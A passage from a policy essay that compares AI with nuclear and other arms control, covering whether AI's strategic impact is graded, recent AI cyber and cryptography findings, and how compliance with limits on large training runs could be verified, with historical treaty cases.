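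One case can't establish the dip, though, and other things changed at the same time. *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*, from the Middle East Institute at NUS, describes how Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, lost many of its leaders and fighters, and how the fall of the Assad government in Syria in December 2024 cut Iran's supply route to it. These setbacks made attacking Iran less risky for reasons unrelated to uranium. North Korea also spent years close to a bomb before its first test in 2006, and nobody attacked it, perhaps because its artillery could reach Seoul.

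The strikes did not settle the matter either. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of all the bombed sites. The IAEA was also "increasingly concerned" about a further enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but not let it inspect. The IAEA can no longer establish how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* concludes that military strikes are not decisive. In terms of the formula, the war probably lowered the chance of detection and may well have raised the value Iran places on a bomb, both of which make cheating more attractive.

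### Is the impact of AI graded?

A nuclear programme that has produced half the material needed for one bomb can't build a nuclear weapon with it, but an AI model half as good as the best one can still write software, translate intercepted messages and plan supply routes.

Getting value from AI also takes time. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. How well a state absorbs such a technology often matters more than whether the state invented it. This limits what a country can gain from having the best model for a few months. Leads have lasted only about that long, since the best open-weight models are not far behind the leader and other American companies are usually closer.

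The main counterargument is that AI could speed up its own development. Suppose a developer's capability first doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before because its models help with the research. Suppose also that a rival follows the same path six months later.

| Doublings the leader has completed | Months since the leader started | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
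|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 times |
| 5 | 20 | about 4 times |
| 8 | 25 | about 11 times |
| 10 | 27 | about 26 times |

The rival is never more than six months behind, but the gap in capability grows as each doubling takes less time than the last. If every doubling took six months, the leader would stay twice as capable. So even though a short lag is the best evidence that AI's impact is graded, it doesn't rule out a step later. Doublings may well not keep getting faster, because experiments need chips and time, however clever the researcher. The rival could also steal the leader's methods or train on its models' answers.

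Even a 26-fold advantage would still have to give a state power over other states. The Modern War Institute essay describes a possible "wonder weapon" that gets past cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. The biggest obstacle is that the enemy may have nuclear weapons. Lalwani listed three ways to overcome this obstacle: destroying the whole arsenal in a first strike, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

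*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, thinks AGI will not enable a state to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. The attacker could not test its plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its launch systems off outside networks. Winter-Levy is similarly doubtful about finding submarines, because seawater blocks radar and an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment. But he concedes that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, so submarines could become vulnerable for a time.

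Fearon's point about testing holds however capable AI becomes, since no simulation can make a president certain that the enemy has no hidden missiles. The point about countermeasures is weaker because it depends on the defender having time to adapt, which rapid AI self-improvement would take away. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation. For now, a decisive and lasting lead over a well-armed nuclear power seems possible but unlikely. Such a lead seems considerably easier to gain over a state without nuclear weapons.

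The belief that strategic impact comes in a step can affect a treaty even if it is wrong. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so the fear that a rival is close to a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if no such strike is possible. Belief in a step also makes cheating more attractive. If a government thinks that exceeding a limit by 10 percent gives it a 10 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, its expected gain from cheating rises from about 1.4 to 11.4. With a penalty of 20, the detection rate needed to deter it rises from 6 to 36 percent. A government that expects to cross the threshold first also has little reason to accept monitoring.

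If AI's strategic impact came in a step, that step would also lack the clear line that helps nuclear treaties. The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 because aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive dust, and some senior officials still refused to believe it. According to the Modern War Institute essay, superintelligence is unlikely to produce an equivalent signal. Even its developers may take a while to agree that they have built it.

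### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, rather than releasing it generally, and called this initiative Project Glasswing.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this description against the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Leading models' scores on the index had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

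The evidence is less clear on whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million of credits for using the model, and a search on that scale with older models might also have found a great many. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited networking tool, and raised four false alarms.

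Observers disagreed about what to call this. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, saw "a dangerous threshold effect". The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the model was roughly on trend given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that its hacking ability had crossed into frightening territory. These views are compatible because Epoch AI measured a jump in capability over time, while Fox and Mowshowitz described what a given level of capability lets an attacker do.

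Mythos Preview's lead was short, which is the important fact for strategic impact. By July Kimi K3 had matched it once on AISI's simulated company network. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the most powerful of those capabilities to trusted testers. As far as the public record shows, nobody used the interval to gain a lasting advantage over other states.

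At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, seven months is about one and a half doublings, which would be worth 15 on the invented slope, compared with 100 for the step. This comparison is crude because AISI and Epoch AI measure different things, but it fits the rest of the evidence, which suggests Mythos Preview is an unusually steep part of a slope.

Anthropic also chose to give the model to defenders first. A government that had the same lead and kept the model to itself could have spent those months breaking into its rivals' networks and installing hidden access. Some of that access might have lasted after the rivals caught up, so the value of a lead depends partly on who holds it and how they use it.

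### The December 2026 cryptography findings

The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 are a harder case for the view that AI's impact is graded. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They withheld their methods. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed that a discovery about algorithms in current use was new and valid.

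Codebreaking has a threshold. An eavesdropper who can't break a cipher learns almost nothing from the messages it protects, while one who can may be able to read all of them, including any recorded years earlier. The advantage is greatest when it is secret, because the victims keep using the broken cipher. A state with an AI model only slightly better than its rivals' might therefore gain a great deal if the model helped it break a cipher in secret.

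So far, the findings do not amount to a step of that size. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not cracked encryption by early December but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the cost of an attack still matters, and it will fall by degrees. The discoveries also had precedents. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described researchers using Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

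Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also seems to have been short. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that the weakness affects a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography, a method that protects web browsing, messaging and banking. According to the report, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. These dates come from anonymous sources, and both companies declined to publish exact ones. It is also unclear from the word "replicated" whether OpenAI already knew there was a weakness to find. Knowing that would have made its search much easier.

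It is harder to say how close Chinese developers are. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that Chinese models helped researchers in Finland and China find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. Those may be ordinary software mistakes, which are usually easier to find than a flaw in the underlying mathematics. American officials evidently thought their lead was worth protecting. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, partly because it feared China would steal it, although the National Security Agency denies slowing technological advances.

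Defenders can also reduce the advantage by moving to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, and once everyone has done the same, the weakness will be useful only for reading old messages. The impact is probably best described as a small, temporary step within a larger gradual increase. General capability rose fairly smoothly until it could undermine a particular system that many people depended on. There may be more such systems, and it is hard to write a treaty around them because nobody can list them in advance.

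### What would show that AI's curve has a step

Several observations would count as evidence that AI's impact is becoming binary:

- The leading developer's advantage grows over several generations of models, although its rivals have similar amounts of computing power.
- AI research keeps speeding up when the supply of chips and human researchers doesn't.
- Defenders with a model six months old lose almost every contest against attackers with the newest one, where previously they held their own.
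- An AI-made discovery gives its owner a large advantage that rivals can't copy, steal or protect themselves against within a year or so.
- Nuclear powers start to act as if their deterrent were in danger, for example by dispersing missiles or sending more submarines to sea, and cite AI as the reason.

The last of these would be the strongest evidence, because the evidence that the impact of nuclear weapons comes in a step also consists mostly of how other states behave. But it might come too late to help negotiators, and governments could be responding to a false alarm.

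Developers' relative progress is easier to follow, but public releases are a poor guide to it. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were unreleased, and the companies told the American government well before they told anyone else. One company's growing lead could therefore go unnoticed abroad for months while outside testers kept reporting the usual short gap between published models.

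## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

A technology can do well on all three questions and still be a poor candidate for a treaty, because each side has to check whether the other is complying. Satellites and spies can do part of this checking. For the rest, a government has to let foreign inspectors into its factories, bases or data centres, where they may also learn things that would help their country win a war.

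Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because checking compliance can expose secrets. Arms races puzzle them as wars do, because both sides would be better off agreeing on the likely outcome and saving the money. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation, but a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman think governments refuse because monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

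### The least and the most that inspectors can see

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. In any short period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Monitoring detects the attempt with probability τ. G is how much better off the first state would be with the new weapon than without a deal, and S is the most that the deal can offer it as a reward for complying. It loses S if the other state either detects the attempt or discovers the finished weapon. Ignoring the discount for delay, it keeps the deal if

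(λ + (1 − λ) × τ) × S ≥ λ × G − k

so the chance of detection has to be at least

τ = ((λ × G − k) / S − λ) / (1 − λ)

The table uses invented values, with S at 20 and k at 1.

| Situation | λ | G | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arming, moderate prize | 10% | 50 | 11% |
| Slow arming, large prize | 10% | 100 | 39% |
| Fast arming, large prize | 20% | 100 | 94% |

Suppose the watching state's own intelligence would detect an attempt 30 percent of the time. That is enough for the first row, so the two states can make a deal without inspectors. In the other rows, a deal requires cooperation, such as site visits or declarations. Now suppose that raising detection above 60 percent would expose so many weak points that the watching state would prefer to attack. The states could then still make a deal with inspectors in the second row, but they couldn't make one in the third.

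In the model, if inspectors learned only whether the other side was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. This result assumes that governments want to save the cost of arming. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

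The choice of what to limit affects both sides of the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production needs a few large plants. Weapons work is easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors might have to visit many military bases.

### Iraq and the missile factories

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq repeatedly obstructed the United Nations inspectors who were looking for its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still wanted to keep inspectors out because the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials concluded from the obstruction that Iraq was hiding weapons.

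Saddam lived in palaces that were big enough to conceal weapons work, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and recordings captured after the 2003 invasion show officials discussing the danger to the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting the regime. That goes further than the evidence, since Washington had other reasons to want Saddam gone, but they explain well why a government that is complying might still obstruct inspectors.

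Negotiators can make the trade-off less severe, as they did in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles that travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories.

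The later proposal gave inspectors access to only one missile production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that in practice American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah.

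Besides Iraq and the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman examine the period between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies its forces had. Together these three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending a better inspection scheme would have prevented.

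### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly every military technology has a civilian relative, so they replace the yes-or-no label "dual use" with two scales. One is distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian use, which has four attributes:

- Physical properties: a warship has heavy guns and armour, while a dangerous microbe looks much the same in a weapons laboratory and a vaccine laboratory.
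- Development: some weapons require their own factories and methods, while others come off the same production line as civilian goods.
- Doctrine and deployment: armed forces may keep and use their equipment in places and ways that civilians don't.
- Speed of conversion: the longer it takes to turn a civilian product into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

The other scale, integration, measures how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on how pervasive the technology is and on its marginal cost, since cheaper technologies spread further. The military and civilian levels can differ. For example, armies use artillery for many tasks, while civilians use it for little besides avalanche control.

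Low distinguishability means inspectors need to see more, and high integration means they learn more about other things while looking. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a treaty on armed drones. Inspectors might have to visit civilian drone factories to check that nobody was secretly making armed ones. During these visits, they would learn a good deal about the country's capacity to build every other kind of military drone, and perhaps some trade secrets.

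The two scales produce four predictions, which Vaynman and Volpe tested on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in modern times. Some technologies changed category, so the test covers 29 episodes.

| Technology | Prediction | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, niche | Best prospects | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 |
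| Hard to distinguish, niche | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, long-range rockets before 1970 |
| Easy to distinguish, integrated | Modest prospects, with national intelligence or tightly limited inspections | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to distinguish, integrated | A "dead zone" for agreements | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

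The results mostly fit the theory. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. States also reached many agreements on conventional weapons that were easy to distinguish, eight of which included no cooperative monitoring. The record is more mixed for niche technologies that are hard to distinguish. States limited nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe treat the firearms and hypersonic cases as neutral because governments had other reasons not to want limits.

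The most promising category contains only two episodes, and the people who devised the theory also classified the technologies. Technologies that changed category are better evidence, especially when the same two governments were negotiating before and after the change.

### Long-range missiles and anti-satellite weapons

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

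Space rockets then became larger, kept their liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites with a lot of supporting equipment, while missiles moved into hardened underground silos. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles.

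Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better satellites, although Vaynman is an author of both papers. The explanations are compatible, since a photograph can identify a military launch site only if military sites look different from civilian ones. Satellites could already photograph the main sites in 1964, so better cameras alone probably weren't enough. But counting every silo in a country as large as the Soviet Union surely required good coverage too.

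Space technology changed in the opposite direction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but contained no verification provisions, because American officials were confident that they could detect a violation with their own intelligence. At the time satellites had few uses, and military and scientific ones looked and behaved differently. During the 1970s satellites gained more uses, and the two kinds became harder to tell apart. For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

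Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it, and they suspected the Soviet Union of hiding weapons on other satellites. Inspections might have settled these questions, but by then satellites were guiding and informing ordinary military forces. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might disclose enough to pose an unacceptable risk.

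Poor relations between the superpowers can't fully explain these failures. The two governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in mid-1979, and the first anti-satellite talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. In the late 1980s they agreed on detailed inspections for missiles but still reached no agreement on anti-satellite weapons. But the Reagan administration's plans for missile defence in space gave it another reason to avoid limits, so verification was probably not the only obstacle.

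### Why states let nuclear inspectors in

Vaynman and Volpe class military and civilian nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, even though nuclear technology has the best-known inspection system. Enrichment plants serve both purposes, and a 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

Countries could tolerate nuclear inspections because reactors and enrichment plants are mostly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A foreign inspector with full access to one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear technology from industry. They raised no wider security concern, and they saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

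Iraq shows that whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets depends on where a state does its nuclear work as well as on the technology. Inspecting a dictator's home could expose more than inspecting a power station. The 2015 agreement with Iran avoided some of this difficulty by providing for comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend the omission, arguing that visits to the bases might have helped the United States choose targets, so Iran might have rejected a deal that included them.

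### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about AI. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the software, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. They also expect AI to become part of so many weapons and products that no government would allow such access, which would put AI in the dead zone. They suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

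The forecast extends the theory beyond the cases that tested it. The data set leaves out components, production methods, support systems and technologies that improve other weapons. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe quickly code some of these omitted technologies. They code semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no treaty between rivals limits either. But they don't count this as support for their theory, because they argue that states had little to gain from mutual restraint in such technologies, so the lack of treaties doesn't show that verification was the problem. The same caution applies to using these cases to predict AI's future.

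The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects more broadly that counting and capping weapons makes no sense for AI, which it sees as an industrial competition over chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection, like Horowitz and Kahn's claim that AI is not a weapon, is weaker against a rule about objects that inspectors can count, such as chips and large data centres.

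A rule can also avoid the need to distinguish military from civilian use by covering both. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have made it much easier to check that nobody was building tanks. But the ban would have been absurdly disruptive to civilian life. Requiring governments to declare every large training run, whatever its purpose, would be far less disruptive. Inspectors would still have to tell training from other uses of the same chips, and they might still learn too much.

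A narrower limit is not always easier to verify. Lin (2025) thinks limits on AI in nuclear command are unlikely because checking them would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. The relevant software is part of some of the most secret systems a state has. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons, but points to progress outside traditional arms control formats. States can promise to keep a human in control without agreeing on inspections, but a suspicious rival then has less reason to trust the promise.

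### Checks within a state and checks between states

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) says that people who want to borrow from nuclear verification often confuse IAEA safeguards with arms control verification. Safeguards are used inside a state to establish that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control verification lets the parties to an agreement check each other, and its form depends on what they agreed. For example, the INF Treaty's inspections were extremely intrusive, while the network that monitors for nuclear tests works entirely from a distance.

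For AI, checks within a state would mean watching how companies and laboratories use their chips. Checks between states would have to convince the United States and China that the other was keeping an agreement. A government could supervise its own companies very well and still fail to convince a rival, which might suspect the government itself of cheating.

Both kinds of nuclear verification have a respectable record. Baker finds no known major failure of the Additional Protocol. Baker finds the same for the strongest systems for checking missile limits and test bans, although states made few serious attempts to cheat.

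### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each side would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. Developers could train models of any size, but an undeclared run above the threshold would be a violation. The agreement is meant to give each government warning, so that neither is surprised by what the other has built.

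National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A technical secretariat run by both countries would receive limited reports of chip use and compare them with inventories and other evidence. If the secretariat found a discrepancy, it could ask for controlled access to a site. Other countries that host chips would also have to cooperate.

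Daley assumes that both governments want such warning. That is plausible if each expects to be ahead at some times and behind at others, and if small leads don't last. It is much less plausible if AI's strategic impact comes all at once rather than gradually.

Inspectors would need several kinds of evidence, and each would also reveal something that a government or company might prefer to hide.

| What inspectors need to know | Possible evidence | What else it might reveal |
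|---|---|---|
| How many covered chips exist, and where | Inventories and site visits | How quickly the state could mobilise computing power |
| Whether a cluster is training a large model | Chip use, connections and network traffic | Bottlenecks, and how the laboratory organises its training |
| How large the run is | Records of computation over time | The pace of experiments and the reliability of the hardware |
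| Whether there are undeclared clusters | Satellite images, power use and intelligence | Which sites do national security work |

The accounting would have to be quite exact. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days on chips like Nvidia's H200 at 40 percent utilisation. A country with a million such chips has 365 million chip-days a year. If 1 percent of them were missing from its records, that would be 3.65 million chip-days, more than enough for the run. Missing chip-days scattered over thousands of small sites would be less worrying than the same number in one large cluster, because training works best on closely connected chips.

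Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. At a plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. That is one reason they also rely on seals and cameras.

Timing matters as much as accuracy, because if the secretariat discovers a violation after the model is finished and copied, it is too late to prevent it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast process for challenging suspicious activity, and agreed consequences that start with closer inspection and can extend to the loss of market access.

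### Proving a result without showing the work

Several technical proposals are meant to let inspectors confirm that a state is complying without seeing much else. The most basic is a chip that keeps a signed record of how much computation it has done. Inspectors would still have to visit sites to confirm that the chips were present and that nobody had tampered with them, but they would not need to see the model or its data.

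Cryptography can hide even the record. In outline, the process might work like this:

1. The data centre gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, a short code that commits it to their contents without revealing them.
2. Both governments agree on a program that adds up the computation and compares the total with the threshold.
3. The data centre runs the program on its private records.
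4. Inspectors receive the answer, along with a proof that the agreed program ran correctly on the records it had committed to.

Lawfare describes this general technique and considers it a great improvement on human inspectors, who see sensitive things whether or not they need to. It could also make international inspection easier to trust, because anyone can check the proof. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral third party could in principle see everything and report only whether a state was complying, but states may doubt its honesty or fear that spies have penetrated it, as the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

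The proof covers only the records that go into it, so it can't show that the records are complete or that there isn't another data centre. The IAEA's early safeguards had the same weakness. Inspectors would still need chip inventories, satellites and intelligence to find undeclared clusters. Either China would also have to trust records from American-designed chips, or the United States would have to trust records from Chinese ones.

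A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but many answers together can expose secrets. If a hundred sites answered one question every day, the secretariat would collect 36,500 answers a year. Daley warns that a series of such reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly when combined with data on electricity use, hiring and publications. Inspectors could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI. Because better analysis would help with spying as well as with detecting cheating, a government might respond to improved monitoring by handing over less data.

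Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Recent work on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has yet shown that such protection would work across a whole monitoring system against a government determined to extract secrets from it.

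The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a scalable verification system may take a few years of intense effort, and that the most sensitive computing would need serious investment in data centre security. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting the data centres used for large-scale AI development would cost about as much as nuclear nonproliferation inspections, or less. He also argues that states should be able to tolerate revealing where their data centres are, since nearly all have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities and the superpowers even disclosed those of their nuclear weapon bases. This comparison is reasonable for locations but less convincing for the work done inside data centres, because any rival could benefit from learning a laboratory's training methods, while a missile base's location is mainly useful in a war.

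### How much doubt governments will accept

No monitoring system catches everything, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the science. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

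Daley expects similar arguments about AI. Negotiators would have to agree on how large an undeclared run the system must catch, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents of a treaty could point to every imaginable way of cheating and demand more access. That would increase the fear of spying, so governments would restrict the data they provide, leaving more doubt for opponents to exploit.

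Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* claims that nuclear nonproliferation happened largely because technology let adversaries verify each other's promises. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, at home as well as abroad. The history fits their view better. The difference between three inspections and seven was political, and the INF inspections became possible partly because Soviet leaders decided that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real strength. But technology limits the compromises politicians can make. A sensor that ignored permitted missiles made the INF compromise much easier to accept.

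Building confidence in a new verification method also takes a long time. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so Daley proposes short rounds of joint testing in which governments, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists find out what each method detects and what information it leaks. Some unofficial work between the United States and China has begun. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, examined what the two governments could realistically check.

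Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand when they have the political will. Nuclear inspections grew this way. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the long-range missiles on which their security depended.

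## How the questions fare against past treaties

The three questions came from a comparison of nuclear weapons and AI, so they naturally distinguish between those two. A harder test is to apply them to other weapons and compare the answers with what happened. States have concluded treaties on poison gas, biological weapons, battleships, anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers, which otherwise have little in common.

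If the questions worked as a checklist, the ideal technology for a treaty would do concentrated harm, depend on inputs that someone can withhold, and provide its strategic value all at once rather than gradually, and each side could check the other's compliance. The answers in the table apply to the object each treaty limited, so the first row covers chemical weapons, not the chemical industry.

| Weapon and agreements | Is the harm concentrated? | Can anyone withhold the inputs? | Strategic impact | Can each side check? | What happened |
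|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | Yes | Hardly | Graded | Use is visible, but stocks need inspectors | Little battlefield use in the Second World War, declared stocks destroyed, some violations |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | No | Graded, and uncertain | No | Most states complied, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Battleships, 1922 and 1930 | Yes | Not from the main naval powers | Graded | Yes, by ordinary observation | Limits lasted until 1936 |
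| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Yes | No | Graded | Partly | 162 members, five withdrawals since December 2025 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | No | Graded | Hardly, before use | No known deployment |

All five weapons do well on concentration of harm, partly because negotiators rarely choose an object as broad as chemistry or shipping. All five do badly on control of inputs and on whether strategic value rises in a step rather than gradually. Anyone who used the questions as a checklist would have advised against every one of these treaties.

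The inputs question's failure to match past treaties is the easier one to explain. Withholding an input is meant to stop a state that wants a weapon, but these treaties are mostly promises by states that could have the weapon and agreed to forgo or limit it. For example, other states don't need to keep chlorine from a government that has decided not to use gas.

### Gas in two world wars

In 1899 European states banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. When the French and British governments protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. Soon both sides were openly breaking the ban by firing gas shells.

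The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union hardly used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, though each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and they destroyed whole cities from the air. The treaty had looked weak when the war began. It had no inspections and let states keep their stocks, many members had declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy used gas first, and any industrial state could make gas.

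The three questions have the same answers for both wars, so they can't explain the difference. Scharre and Lamberth think that armies had learned how little gas achieved. It killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome. By 1939 both sides expected that using it would bring retaliation in kind and no great advantage. The exceptions support this explanation. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and the Syrian government later used it on civilians who had no gas masks and no way to retaliate.

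The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and banned possession. This required inspectors, since a stockpile of shells is easier to hide than a gas attack. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, so inspections did not stop a government that saw a benefit in cheating.

### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

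The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 fares worst in the table. Pathogens can multiply from a tiny sample, and much of the equipment for growing them also makes vaccines. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was building its second generation of biological weapons while joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and the secret programme continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not establish the cause until they visited the city in 1992.

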